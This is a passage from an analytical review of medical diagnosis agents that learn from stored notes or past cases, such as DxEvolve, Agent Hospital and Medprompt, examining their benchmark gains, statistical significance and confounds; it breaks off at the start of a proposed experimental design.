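A memory built from simulated patients is limited to the knowledge in its simulator. *Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DxEvolve, a doctor agent that practises on real patient records instead. Its language model stays frozen, and it writes one short note after each patient. DxEvolve provides the best evidence so far that such notes can help with real patients at another hospital, perhaps even with diseases that the memory doesn't cover.

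### Four diagnoses from one hospital

The records come from MIMIC-CDM, a benchmark that Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024) presented in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*. They built it from MIMIC-IV, a database of de-identified records from a hospital in Boston. The benchmark has 2,400 patients who came to the emergency department with abdominal pain, and each has one of four diagnoses: appendicitis (957 patients), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder; 648), pancreatitis (538), or diverticulitis (inflammation of small pouches in the colon wall; 257).

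The doctor agent starts with the patient's history and has to request the physical examination, laboratory tests and scans. The program returns what the hospital recorded, or replies that the result isn't available. Hager and colleagues excluded patients whose history named the disease. They also cut the radiologists' conclusions from the scan reports, because the conclusions would have made the task trivial.

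The remaining findings can still nearly reveal the diagnosis. For 83% of the patients with appendicitis, the radiologist described the appendix as dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. An agent that requests the right scan then has most of what it needs to make the diagnosis, so advice about which tests to order can raise accuracy a lot even if the agent gets no better at interpreting the results.

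The histories also contain some hindsight, because doctors write discharge summaries after they know the diagnosis. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (Zhu, Li and Mao, 2026) measured the effect on other MIMIC-IV patients, with 50 groups of diagnoses to choose from. Four language models were right 45.3% of the time when they read the discharge history, and 25.4% when they read a reconstruction of what the staff knew on arrival. Deleting the names of diseases left the gap unchanged. Some of the gap is legitimate, since a doctor could have learned part of the history at the bedside. Interactive agents also scored higher with the discharge history, but their ranking barely changed. High absolute scores on MIMIC-CDM are therefore less trustworthy than a comparison of the same agent with and without its notes.

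### How a patient becomes a note

Ren and colleagues call the notes "diagnostic cognition primitives". Each note has three parts: a description of how the patient presented, advice on tests, and advice on reaching the diagnosis. In one of their examples, the agent had diagnosed a woman with a bowel obstruction caused by scar tissue when she really had cholecystitis. Shortened and reworded, the note it wrote afterwards is:

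> A fairly young woman who has had abdominal surgery presents with sharp pain on the right side of the abdomen, vomiting and chills. The correct diagnosis is cholecystitis, which is often mistaken for obstruction from scar tissue. The workup starts with a physical examination, followed by blood tests, a pregnancy test and an abdominal ultrasound. CT is for cases where the ultrasound is unclear and an obstruction still seems likely. The gallbladder is the first thing to consider, and past surgery alone is not enough reason to settle on an obstruction. Gallstones with local tenderness favour cholecystitis.

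When the model writes a note, its prompt contains the correct diagnosis, the tests that the patient's real doctors ordered, and automatic feedback based on rules for each disease. For instance, if the agent failed to request a suitable scan for suspected appendicitis, the feedback specifies which scan to request and when ultrasound is preferable to CT. The notes therefore combine the agent's experience with the decisions of experienced doctors and some guideline knowledge.

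Before diagnosing a new patient, the agent must search its notes at least once. It writes a short description of the patient, and the program retrieves the notes whose presentations have the highest cosine similarity to this description. The agent must also search a collection of 35 clinical guidelines, and it can search PubMed, a database of medical papers. The agent is instructed to ignore any note that conflicts with the patient's findings.

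### What the notes added in Boston

Ren and colleagues tested four open-weight models on 400 held-out patients from MIMIC-CDM. Adding the notes to the agent raised accuracy by an average of 9.1 percentage points, or about 36 more correct diagnoses per model. Removing the guideline and PubMed searches from the full agent lowered accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points.

The notes already contained guideline-based advice from the automatic feedback, which left less for the guideline search to add. The results therefore don't show that experience is ten times as useful as guidelines. A fairer test would start with neither source and add each one separately.

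Most of the gain came early. For the three models whose progress Ren and colleagues plotted, the first 1,000 patients added 8.97 points and the next 1,000 added 0.9. The stronger models kept improving a little while the weaker ones levelled off. By the halfway point, the memory would have held roughly 400 notes about appendicitis and 100 about diverticulitis, the rarest of the four diseases. The agent may have learned most of what there was to learn about four common conditions, or it may mainly have needed to learn which four answers the benchmark accepts. Both explanations would produce much the same curve. Testing a memory of twenty notes, five per disease, would help distinguish them.

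Ren and colleagues also looked at the patients the agent got wrong without notes but right with them. For these patients, a larger share of the retrieved notes came from earlier mistakes than for patients overall. They conclude that the agent learns more from mistakes than from successes. That may be true, but difficult patients probably resemble earlier difficult patients, so the retriever would find more notes about mistakes for them whether or not those notes helped. Repeating the test without any notes from failed cases would give a clearer answer.

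The notes seem to improve somewhat as the agent handles more patients. Two physicians rated 20 notes from the first 300 patients and 20 from the last 300, without knowing which were which. The average rating rose from 4.17 to 4.47 on a five-point scale covering correctness, practical usefulness and generality. The early notes were more often tied to the original patient, and the later ones explained more clearly what to do and when.

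The retrieval logs are weaker evidence than Ren and colleagues suggest. Notes from the last 300 patients made up 15% of the memory. They accounted for 12.4% to 13.5% of retrievals overall, and 13.9% to 15.9% when the notes corrected an error. Ren and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the late notes are more useful, but the program retrieved them about as often as it would have by picking notes at random.

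### Patients from a Chinese hospital

The more important test used 293 patients from the Chinese PLA General Hospital in Beijing. Of these, 243 had appendicitis, cholecystitis or pancreatitis, 39 had a liver abscess and 11 had a urinary tract infection. The memory came entirely from 2,000 Boston patients. The table shows how much of the gain came from the notes and how much came from DxEvolve's other features, such as its instructions and guideline search. The starting point is the simpler agent from Hager and colleagues' benchmark.

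| Test patients | Total gain (points) | From the notes | From everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, four diagnoses | 11.2 | 9.1 | 2.1 |
| Beijing, three shared diagnoses, translated records | 10.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Beijing, original Chinese records | 11.9 | 6.3 | 5.6 |
| Beijing, two diagnoses absent from the memory | 17.1 | 4.5 | 12.6 |

The paper's abstract reports a 17.1% gain on the two new diagnoses, but nearly three quarters of that gain did not come from the notes. On the shared diagnoses, the notes helped about half as much in Beijing as in Boston. Part of their benefit in Boston was therefore probably specific to the hospital or the benchmark, although differences between the patients could also explain the drop.

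Still, the 4.5 points are harder to explain by copying than any of the other results. No note in the memory came from a patient with a liver abscess or a urinary tract infection, so an agent that copied an earlier patient's diagnosis from a retrieved note would get all 50 of these patients wrong, as would a nearest-neighbour vote. Knowing the benchmark's four accepted answers would also mislead the agent. If the notes did help, they must have contained something more general, such as which scan to order or a warning against settling on a diagnosis too early. Agent Hospital's results on simulated patients include no comparable test.

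Better choice of laboratory tests is an unlikely explanation, because the Beijing records kept all the laboratory results in a single field and the agent received all of them whichever test it requested. The remaining explanations are advice about scans and advice about weighing the findings.

The trouble is that the result depends on very few patients. Ren and colleagues averaged the gains for the two diseases. If they gave both diseases equal weight, one more correct diagnosis among the 11 patients with urinary tract infections would add

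½ × 1/11 ≈ 4.5 points,

which is the entire effect. If they pooled the 50 patients instead, it would amount to two or three more correct diagnoses. Chance could easily produce either. Averaging over four models helps less than it seems to, because all four diagnosed the same patients.

There is also no condition with mismatched memory, so it is unclear how much of the 4.5 points, or of the 9.1 points in Boston, depends on what the notes contain. The full agent has to stop, summarise the patient's case and run an extra search, and that alone might prevent some hasty diagnoses.

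### Learning the answer set

Because the benchmark has only four diagnoses, notes can raise the score by teaching the agent how the benchmark works. A model without notes might answer "gallstones" for a patient with cholecystitis, which is partly right but doesn't count. Meditron, a medical language model, did this for most of the cholecystitis patients in Hager and colleagues' comparison of models with doctors. One note that DxEvolve retrieved gives "acute cholecystitis" as the correct answer and lists biliary colic, the pain that gallstones cause, among the mistakes. This is useful medical advice, but it also shows the model which wording to use.

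An easy way to measure this effect would be to give the agent without notes a list of the four possible diagnoses. If the list closed most of the 9.1-point gap, the agent with notes would have been learning mainly which diagnoses are possible. Ren and colleagues report no such test, but Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025) provided such a list when they trained a model's weights on the same benchmark in *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning*. A broader benchmark would also help. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (2026) describes one with 10,000 cases and 19 diagnoses, on which the larger models already score between 82% and 88%.

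The notes may also teach habits of test ordering. DxEvolve's choice of tests matched the hospital's records much better than the original agent's, with an average agreement of 0.89 versus 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. But DxEvolve's instructions already require an examination, a laboratory test and a scan, and there is no separate figure for the agent without notes, so the instructions may account for some of the improvement. Knowing how a hospital investigates abdominal pain is a real skill that new junior doctors also have to learn. A one-page protocol might be enough to teach it, though, in which case the agent wouldn't need thousands of notes.

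The narrow range of diagnoses also complicates the comparison with doctors. On a separate set of 80 patients, DxEvolve reached 90.4% with its best model, while four doctors averaged 88.8%. The doctors had an advantage, because they received all the relevant information at once and the agent had to ask for it. But they didn't know there were only four diagnoses. Hager and colleagues had mixed in 20 patients with other conditions, such as gastritis and hernia, to keep the doctors from noticing the pattern. DxEvolve could draw on notes about the benchmark's other 2,320 patients, all of whom had one of the four diseases.

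The 1.6-point difference amounts to about one patient. Three of the doctors were still in training and averaged 87.5%. The fourth, who had 29 years of experience, scored 92.5%, higher than the agent. Ren and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't a head-to-head comparison, but they also write that DxEvolve surpassed the human expert.

### Raw cases in place of notes

DxEvolve was never tested with the raw records of similar patients in place of the notes, so its results don't show whether writing lessons is better than showing the model what happened to those patients. The nearest test is in *CDEG* (Dai, Meng and colleagues, 2026), which used other hospital admissions from MIMIC-IV. Four models drew on 573 practice cases and then diagnosed 200 held-out patients and 107 simulated patients based on MedQA questions.

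In one condition, the program retrieved the full transcript of a similar case that an agent had diagnosed correctly. In another, it retrieved a note of 50 to 100 words distilled from the practice cases. Averaged over the four models, the transcript raised accuracy on the hospital patients by 2.5 points and the note by 3.25, so distilling the cases into notes gained less than a point. Neither kind of memory helped on the patients made from exam questions, where the transcript lowered accuracy by 0.2 points and the note made no difference.

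These gains are much smaller than DxEvolve's 9.1 points. One reason may be that Dai and colleagues' patients had a far wider range of diseases, which makes it harder to benefit from learning the set of possible answers. But they also used fewer practice cases and retrieved only one item at a time, so the comparison is only suggestive.

Dai and colleagues' own method did much better, with average gains of 7.6 points on the hospital patients and 8.9 on the exam patients. It compares a failed and a successful attempt at diagnosing the same patient and picks out the findings that might explain the difference. A model then chooses between the two diagnoses with and without each finding, and the program keeps the finding only if it changes the choice. About 30% of the findings passed this check. When they skipped it, one model's accuracy fell from 53.0% to 43.5%, below the 48.5% it reached with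 ordinary notes.

This is encouraging for case memory in general, since experience with past patients can evidently help with a different kind of patient if the system checks which details mattered. But GPT-5.5, a strong model, did the checking, and its own medical knowledge may have entered the memory along with the experience.

### The case for notes that doctors can read

Ren and colleagues argue that, for reasons besides accuracy, notes are a better way for medical AI to learn than changes to a model's weights. Doctors can read, correct or remove a note, but they can't inspect what training has spread across a model's weights. DxEvolve also records which practice patient each note came from and whether the agent had diagnosed that patient correctly. When medical standards change, a hospital could revise the affected notes without retraining the model. Feng and colleagues add that training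 is often impractical for hospitals because of privacy rules, computing costs and the risk that the model forgets earlier knowledge.

One of DxEvolve's published notes apparently turns what doctors ordered for one patient into general advice. The note covers patients who develop pancreatitis after their gallbladder has been removed. If their liver enzymes stay high but the ultrasound shows nothing, it recommends ERCP, in which a doctor passes an endoscope down to the bile duct. It advises against CT or MRCP, a type of MRI scan, unless there is a specific reason for it.

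The advice is questionable as a general rule. ERCP can itself cause pancreatitis, so doctors usually prefer a safer test such as MRCP when they aren't sure that something is blocking the duct. A guideline excerpt in the same supplement recommends MRCP or an endoscopic ultrasound for gallstone patients at moderate risk of a stone in the duct. A specialist could spot and fix the problem within minutes, which would be almost impossible if the advice were stored in the model's weights. But somebody has to read the notes first, and the two physicians rated only 40 of about 2,000. Ren and colleagues don't test whether correcting or deleting a note changes later diagnoses as intended.

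A doctor who can read a note also can't be sure that the model will use it as expected. *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers* (2026) tested whether agents' behaviour changed when their stored experience was altered. The agents consistently relied on raw records of past attempts but often overlooked or misinterpreted condensed lessons. A doctor might therefore approve a sensible note that has no effect or that the model misunderstands.

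In DxEvolve's one complete published transcript, it is hard to tell whether the retrieved note helped the diagnosis. When the agent searches its notes, its description of the patient already includes "acute cholecystitis", the final diagnosis, so the note could do little more than confirm it. The description also mentions a narrowing of the bile duct that first appears in a scan the agent orders one step later, which suggests that the transcript is out of order or edited.

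## Comparisons with textbook and real-case retrieval

Practice on simulated patients takes time and computing power, so it is worthwhile only if the resulting notes help more than text that already exists, such as textbooks, exam questions with answers, or hospital records. DxEvolve's results suggest that they might, since removing its notes reduced accuracy far more than removing its guideline and PubMed searches, but the notes already contained guideline advice. Among agents that practise on simulated patients, Agent Hospital's result on MedQA's full English test set comes closest to a direct comparison.

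### Agent Hospital and its rivals on MedQA

Li and colleagues gave the 1,273 questions to four OpenAI models and tried several methods with each. In the simplest, they asked for the answer directly, and in another they asked the model to reason step by step first. In MedAgents, several copies of the model play different specialists and discuss the question. Medprompt retrieves real exam questions with known answers. Agent Hospital's method uses its case base and experience base, and a hybrid version adds MedQA's training questions to the case base.

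| Method | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 58.29% | 78.16% | 88.22% | 95.05% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 64.02% | 83.11% | 90.42% | – |
| MedAgents | 66.30% | 84.45% | 89.24% | – |
| Medprompt | 73.76% | 89.47% | 91.52% | 95.36% |
| Agent Hospital | 74.31% | 89.71% | 92.22% | 96.15% |
| Agent Hospital, hybrid | 76.83% | 91.20% | 92.77% | 96.15% |

Compared with a direct answer, Agent Hospital's memory raised GPT-3.5's score by 16 points and o1-preview's by 1.1. Step-by-step reasoning is a fairer baseline because the doctor agents also reason in steps. Against that baseline, the gains are 10.3 points for GPT-3.5, 6.6 for GPT-4 and 1.8 for GPT-4o. A stronger model has less room to improve, and it probably already has more of the information in the notes. o1-preview scored higher without memory than GPT-4o did with memory from patients, books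 and real exam questions combined.

Medprompt gets nearly the same benefit as Agent Hospital without any simulated patients. It answered seven fewer questions correctly with GPT-3.5, three fewer with GPT-4, nine fewer with GPT-4o and ten fewer with o1-preview.

### How Medprompt works

*Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) presents Medprompt, a method designed to improve GPT-4's exam results through the prompt alone. Its preparation looks a lot like a doctor agent's practice. GPT-4 answers MedQA's training questions one by one, writing out its reasoning before each answer. The program stores the question, reasoning and answer if the answer is right, and otherwise discards the question because the reasoning behind a wrong answer is probably unreliable.

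The program embeds each exam question and puts the five most similar stored questions in the prompt, along with the reasoning stored with them. GPT-4 then answers the exam question five times, with the options in a different order each time, and the program takes the most frequent answer. The shuffling counters GPT-4's tendency to favour certain positions in the list.

Agent Hospital's case base works in almost the same way as Medprompt and uses the same embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002. But Agent Hospital writes rules about its mistakes, while Medprompt discards them, and its stored questions come from simulated patients and medical documents instead of real exams. Under Mitchell's definition, Medprompt learns from experience just as the doctor agent does, though few people would say that it practises medicine.

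GPT-4 scored 81.4% with only five example questions, and Medprompt raised its score to 90.2%. When Nori and colleagues added the components one at a time, the written-out reasoning contributed 3.4 points, and the example questions and the vote contributed 2.2 points each. In a separate test, GPT-4 scored 86.9% with written-out reasoning and the same five examples for every question, but without the vote. If the vote adds another 2.2 points, choosing examples that resemble the question accounts for only about one point of the gain.

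That estimate is rough because, as Nori and colleagues acknowledge, each component's contribution depends on the order in which they are added. Still, most of Medprompt's benefit seems to come from the vote and from well-reasoned examples of any kind. Some of Agent Hospital's gain on the exam may likewise depend little on how well the retrieved cases match the question. Giving the agent random cases from its case base would test this.

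### A lead of nine questions

With GPT-4o, the model that Li and colleagues use for their headline comparison, Agent Hospital leads Medprompt by 0.70 points, or nine questions. If the two methods had taken separate exams of *n* questions each and answered shares p₁ and p₂ correctly, the standard error of the difference would be

SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n ).

With p₁ = 0.9222, p₂ = 0.9152 and n = 1,273, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 points. The lead is only 0.7 points, so chance could easily produce it.

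Both methods were tested on the same questions, however, so a paired test would be more precise. It uses only the questions that one method got right and the other got wrong. If there were 21 such questions and Agent Hospital got 15 of them right, its lead of nine would just reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. But for that to happen, 93 of the 99 questions Agent Hospital got wrong would have to be among the 108 Medprompt got wrong. That much overlap is unlikely, because the two methods put different text in the prompt. Li and colleagues don't report how many questions both methods got wrong.

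Agent Hospital leads with all four models, but the four results are not independent, because each model answered the same questions. Li and colleagues also used these questions to choose how many cases and rules to retrieve. To avoid tuning on their test questions, Nori and colleagues set aside a fifth of each of their nine benchmarks until they had finished designing their prompt, Medprompt. It averaged 91.3% on the questions they had set aside and 90.6% on the rest.

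The ranking also depends on whose Medprompt result one uses. Nori and colleagues reported 90.2% with GPT-4, and 90.6% with twenty examples and eleven votes, both higher than Agent Hospital's 89.71%. Li and colleagues got a lower score, 89.47%, when they ran Medprompt themselves, perhaps because they used a different version of GPT-4.

The fairest reading is a tie, which is a respectable result for Agent Hospital. Medprompt needs thousands of real exam questions with answers, which may not exist for a narrow specialty or a new disease. It also runs the model five times per question and takes a vote, while Li and colleagues describe no such vote for their own agent. The tie shows that a store of generated text can replace real exam questions, but the store also contains the book questions, so the simulated patients may not be the part that matters.

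### Patients, books and rules in the same store

The hybrid version adds real exam questions to Agent Hospital's store. With this addition, the agent answered 32 more questions correctly using GPT-3.5, 19 more using GPT-4, seven more using GPT-4o and no more using o1-preview. For the weaker models at least, the real questions provided useful information that the patients, books and rules had not.

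Medprompt and the hybrid agent both retrieve real exam questions, but the hybrid agent also has everything else in Agent Hospital's memory. It answered 39 more questions correctly than Medprompt with GPT-3.5, 22 more with GPT-4, 16 more with GPT-4o and 10 more with o1-preview. The gap for GPT-3.5 is probably too large to be chance. This comparison may be the best evidence in the paper that adding the generated material to real questions helps, although the prompts also differ in other ways.

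In an ablation, Li and colleagues gave the agent only its cases or only its rules. Either part alone did worse than both together, and the rules seemed to help more than the cases. But removing the case base removes both the patients and the book questions, so it is hard to tell which generated material helped. The rules may also draw partly on books, since the program tests them on questions taken from medical documents.

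Li and colleagues compared Agent Hospital with Medprompt and step-by-step reasoning in eight departments, some clinical and some non-clinical, and Agent Hospital did best in all of them. The non-clinical departments have no patients, so if reading is enough to beat Medprompt there, it might also be enough in cardiology or neurology.

In one published example, an exam question describes a patient with vascular dementia, which results from poor blood flow to the brain. GPT-4o with Medprompt diagnosed a subdural haematoma, a bleed between the brain and its outer covering, and recommended surgery. Agent Hospital retrieved rules about vascular dementia and cases of both conditions, and chose the correct answer, cognitive training. A memory could plausibly help by putting two easily confused diseases side by side, though a textbook page comparing them might have done the same.

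The experiment didn't include versions of the agent that used the same retriever and prompt but stored only book questions or only real exam questions. The 2024 test on respiratory questions included a documents-only version, which accounted for most of GPT-4's gain, but Li and colleagues didn't run that version on the full exam.

### What textbook search achieves by itself

Agent Hospital turns its books into quiz questions before storing them. It is more common to split the books into searchable passages. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2024) tested this approach in *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, using the MedRAG toolkit and MIRAGE, a benchmark of 7,663 questions from five collections, including MedQA's English test set. Their sources were 18 medical textbooks, a clinical reference called StatPearls, nearly 24 million research abstracts from PubMed, and Wikipedia.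 By default, the model read 32 passages and then reasoned step by step. The search used only the question and left out the answer options, since doctors don't have such options when they see real patients.

On MedQA, searching all the sources together made five of the six models slightly worse. GPT-4 fell from 83.97% to 82.80%, and Mixtral, an open-weight model, fell from 64.10% to 60.02%. Only GPT-3.5 improved, from 65.04% to 66.61%. Each score has a standard error of between one and one and a half points, so only Mixtral's change is clearly larger than sampling error. Even searching only the textbooks that Jin and colleagues supplied with the exam raised GPT-3.5's score by less than two and a half points, to between 65.91% and 67.40% depending on the retrieval method.

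Search helped much more when the sources contained a direct answer. On a set of questions about research findings, GPT-3.5's score rose from 36.0% to 67.4%, because the abstracts that answer them are in PubMed and the search usually found the right one first. Most of GPT-3.5's average gain of 11 points across the benchmark came from this set and one other like it. But a textbook seldom describes the patient in an exam question, so the model still has to work out which facts apply.

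GPT-3.5 started at 65.04% in Xiong and colleagues' tests and 64.02% in Li and colleagues'. Textbook passages raised its score by 1 to 2.5 points, while Medprompt and Agent Hospital each raised it by about 10. The studies may have used different versions of the model, and Medprompt's gain includes the effect of the vote. But the gap is large enough to suggest that worked questions, whether from simulated patients, books or earlier exams, help with an exam much more than passages do.

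If a doctor agent's notes beat a search of the Merck Manuals, the reason may be that the notes are written as questions and answers, not that they come from patients. Rewriting the manuals in the same form, as Agent Hospital already does, would remove the difference in format.

The number of passages matters too. On the exam questions, GPT-3.5 could do worse with eight or fewer passages than with none, and accuracy then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of passages, up to 32. Agent Hospital did best with seven items in the prompt. A textbook search limited to seven passages would therefore be a weak baseline, even though the comparison might look equal.

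### When looking things up makes answers worse

*Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025) traced how textbook search goes wrong. GPT-4o and a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered each of 200 questions with and without 16 retrieved passages. Half the questions came from real patients and half were in the style of the US licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts then made more than 80,000 individual judgments of the passages and answers.

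Only 22% of the passages were relevant, and only 15% for the exam-style questions. All 16 passages together supported about a third of the statements that a good answer had to include. GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages and Llama just over a quarter, and most of the passages they cited were irrelevant. With retrieval, GPT-4o's answers were up to 6% less accurate and Llama's were more than 5% less complete. The experts agreed only moderately on whether individual statements were correct, but each expert judged every version of the answers to a question, so the comparison is still reasonably fair.

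Kim and colleagues then tried removing irrelevant passages before the model saw them and rewriting the question to make the search more precise. Together, these remedies improved Llama's accuracy on two harder sets of exam questions by 12% and 8.2%, and GPT-4o's by 3.4% and 6.6%.

Agent Hospital already uses a similar filter, in which a language model checks whether each retrieved rule would help with the current patient. If researchers compared the system with an ordinary textbook search, the filter alone might produce a difference that looked like the benefit of practice. A fair test would filter the textbook passages too.

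### Textbooks and patient records together

Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025) built DoctorRAG to search reference knowledge and patient records at the same time, then removed each source in turn. They filled the knowledge base with MedQA's questions and textbooks, rewritten as short factual statements, and the patient base with about four fifths of the records in each dataset. They tested on the remaining records. The paper appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS as *Towards Doctor-Like Reasoning*.

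The program retrieves patient records by the similarity of their embeddings. To search the knowledge base, it first tags the question with medical concepts, such as disease codes, and considers only statements that share at least one of them. The model then receives both the records and the statements. This is similar to Agent Hospital's arrangement, except that the cases already include diagnoses and no agent has to practise on them.

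The ablation used a Chinese collection of doctor-patient dialogues called DialMed and a set of nephrology exam questions.

| What the model could search | DialMed | Nephrology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Patients and knowledge | 93.56% | 71.73% |
| Knowledge only | 92.20% | 70.21% |
| Patients only | 91.34% | 70.52% |

Removing either source lowered performance by between one and just over two points. The knowledge mattered slightly more on DialMed, and the patient base mattered slightly more on the nephrology questions, although the patient base there presumably held other exam questions. The nephrology differences are too small to support any conclusion. Even if all 655 questions served as the test, a gap of 1.5 points would be about ten questions, well within chance. The DialMed results are more reliable because that collection has almost 12,000 dialogues. They suggest that past cases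 and reference text each add a little that the other lacks.

The results were very different on DDXPlus, the collection of synthetic patients that Wu and colleagues used in *StreamBench*. An ordinary search of reference knowledge raised the score of GLM-4-Plus, a Chinese language model, from 82.07% to 82.19%, while DoctorRAG raised it to 98.27%. GPT-4.1-mini scored 89.60% with no search, 89.78% with an ordinary search and 97.67% with DoctorRAG.

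Past cases seem to add a great deal here that looking things up doesn't, but the test patients have many close matches among the stored ones. DDXPlus has nearly 1.3 million patients and only 49 diseases, so the patient base holds around 21,000 patients per disease, all from the same generator as the test patients. Lu and colleagues excluded only the stored patients that were almost identical to the test patient.

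Lu and colleagues plotted the patients' embeddings and found that those with the same disease form distinct clusters. This supports retrieving similar patients, as they argue, but the same clustering also makes copying the neighbours' diagnosis work. Agent Hospital's patients also come from a generator, and its large gains on simulated patients and small lead on the exam fit the same pattern, in which past cases help a great deal when the next patient comes from the same source but only slightly when the task changes.

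### Simple and elaborate ways to retrieve experience

*GSEM* (Han, Fan and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary retrieval with several memories built from clinical experience. A model made five attempts at each practice case. If some failed, the model compared them with successful ones and wrote down where the reasoning had gone wrong. Each note, or "experience", says when to do something or avoid it. One, for instance, recommends surgery for a certain kind of ectopic pregnancy when methotrexate has failed and the patient is stable but still in pain.

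GSEM links related notes in a network. When a new case arrives, the program finds several promising starting points, and a language model moves from note to note, choosing which to collect and when to stop. Han and colleagues designed this to avoid collecting notes that resemble the case but don't apply to it, or notes that are each sensible but give conflicting advice.

The practice cases came from MedR-Bench, a benchmark of real patient cases from clinical reports. The test used 329 other cases for diagnosis, 148 for treatment, and difficult exam questions from several collections, including MedQA.

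| Model and memory | Diagnosis | Treatment | MedQA questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no memory | 87.87% | 57.43% | 74.62% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, plain RAG | 92.40% | 84.46% | 74.84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, GSEM | 94.22% | 94.59% | 74.84% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, no memory | 89.97% | 60.14% | 74.62% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, plain RAG | 89.06% | 51.35% | 76.37% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, GSEM | 91.49% | 66.89% | 77.02% |

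"Plain RAG" appears to search notes from practice, using word matching and embeddings but no network, although the term suggests a search of textbooks or guidelines. Han and colleagues describe the items it retrieves as "experiences", five per question, and name no collection of reference text. The treatment results for DeepSeek therefore do not appear to compare experience with reference text. The rise from 57.43% to 84.46% compares using experience with using none, and the further rise to 94.59% compares an elaborate search of experience with a simple one.

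DeepSeek produced 85 correct treatment plans without the notes, 125 when it used them with plain RAG, and 140 with GSEM. These gains are far too large to be chance. Qwen's number fell from 89 to 76 with plain RAG and rose only to 99 with GSEM. The two models were about equally good at treatment without notes, so a difference in medical knowledge doesn't obviously explain why DeepSeek gained so much more.

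The model that writes the plan from the notes seems to matter more than the model that selects them. Accuracy was 95.95% when Qwen selected the notes and DeepSeek wrote the plan, and 61.49% when the roles were reversed. DeepSeek may be better at applying advice to a complicated case. It may also be better at learning what kind of plan the benchmark accepts, since the notes come from practice cases in the same collection. Testing with a one-page description of a good answer would help distinguish these explanations.

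A poorly matched lesson from experience can mislead a model just as an irrelevant textbook passage can. Han and colleagues describe a 50-year-old man with an advanced sarcoma whose tumours had begun to shrink on their own, apparently through an immune response after radiotherapy. The right decision was to keep watching him. A rival memory system called ReMe retrieved a note on how to interpret conflicting clinical data, and the model treated the shrinking tumours as a conflict to resolve and recommended a new cancer drug. With GSEM's notes, the model recommended close follow-up. Han and colleagues chose the example to illustrate their method.

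After each case, GSEM can also raise or lower a quality score for the notes it used and adjust the strength of the links between them, without changing their text. IB3 did something similar with its stored examples. With DeepSeek, fifty GSEM updates reduced wrong diagnoses from 19 to 9 and wrong treatments from 8 to 4. Another two hundred updates brought no clear further improvement.

None of these methods helped DeepSeek much on MedQA. Plain RAG and GSEM each raised its score by less than a quarter of a point, and most of the rival systems lowered it, one by almost six points. Qwen gained 2.4 points at most. Han and colleagues suspect that the models' training data included similar questions, so the models could answer from recall and the notes had little to add. Alternatively, lessons from clinical reports may not carry over to exam questions. In either case, MedQA would not capture most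 of the notes' benefit to treatment planning, and an agent's score may overstate or understate how well it practices.

### Memory designs outside medicine

Researchers in other fields have also compared simple and elaborate memories, and have tested more designs. Wei, Sachdeva and colleagues (2025), in *Evo-Memory*, tested more than ten on sequences of tasks that included mathematics, science questions and household chores in a text-based game. One of their own methods, ExpRAG, is a very simple case memory that stores each past task with the agent's answer and whether it was correct, then retrieves those most similar to the current one. A more elaborate method, ReMem, also lets the agent reorganise its memory and delete unhelpful entries while it works on a task.

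On tasks that need a single answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's average score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.54 without memory, 0.59 with ExpRAG and 0.58 with ReMem. ExpRAG beat every other design, and several of the more complicated ones did worse than no memory. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, ReMem scored highest at 0.65, and ExpRAG scored 0.60, just above the baseline of 0.59.

ReMem's extra processing helped more clearly on tasks with many steps. Claude completed 78% of them with ReMem and 63% with ExpRAG. ReMem also helped when the memory contained failed attempts as well as successful ones. Adding the failures lowered Gemini's success rate on the household chores from 59% to 25% with ExpRAG, but only from 66% to 57% with ReMem. A doctor agent takes a history, orders tests and sometimes gets the diagnosis wrong. Its work is more like these tasks than like an exam, so simple retrieval may not be enough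 for it.

ReMem also helped more when the tasks in a collection were similar to one another (the correlation was 0.72 for Gemini and 0.56 for Claude). Performance improved a lot on household chores, which follow recurring patterns, and less on advanced mathematics and science questions. A simulator that draws all its patients from a few hundred encyclopedia entries is therefore close to the most favourable task for a memory, because many of its cases will be alike.

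In *MemEvolve*, Guibin Zhang, Haotian Ren and colleagues (2025) found even less benefit from existing designs. They added seven published memory systems to an agent that researches questions on the web and tested each on three benchmarks. None improved the results on all three, and one, ExpeL, lowered the score on every benchmark. On one benchmark, the agent answered 69.09% of the questions correctly without memory, and only one system raised that score, to 69.70%.

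Their own method does better by changing the design of the memory as well as its contents. A language model examines where the current memory failed and proposes new ways to write, store, search and maintain it. The program tests each proposal on 60 tasks and keeps the best. After three rounds on a separate set of tasks, the resulting design raised the agent's scores by 3.5 to 5 points on all three benchmarks, none of which was used to develop it.

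Guibin Zhang and colleagues attribute ExpeL's failure to its having been developed for simpler tasks than long web research. Li and colleagues also developed Agent Hospital's memory on simpler material, using patients whose records follow an encyclopedia and tuning its retrieval on exam questions. Its design might need to change before it could help with the incomplete and contradictory records of a real clinic, even if every stored case were correct.

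## How the missing comparison could be run

Agent Hospital and its rivals differ in their prompts, retrieval and voting as well as in what they store, so comparing their exam scores can't separate the effects of practice and lookup. An experiment to separate them would change only the stored text. The design below is a proposal, though earlier studies have tried parts of it. *MedEvoEval* compared no memory, mismatched lessons and relevant lessons on the same 100 cases, and Dai and colleagues compared full transcripts with distilled notes on real hospital admissions. Neither study used patients written from an encyclopedia, so neither could compare such patients with the encyclopedia text itself.

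### Eight arms

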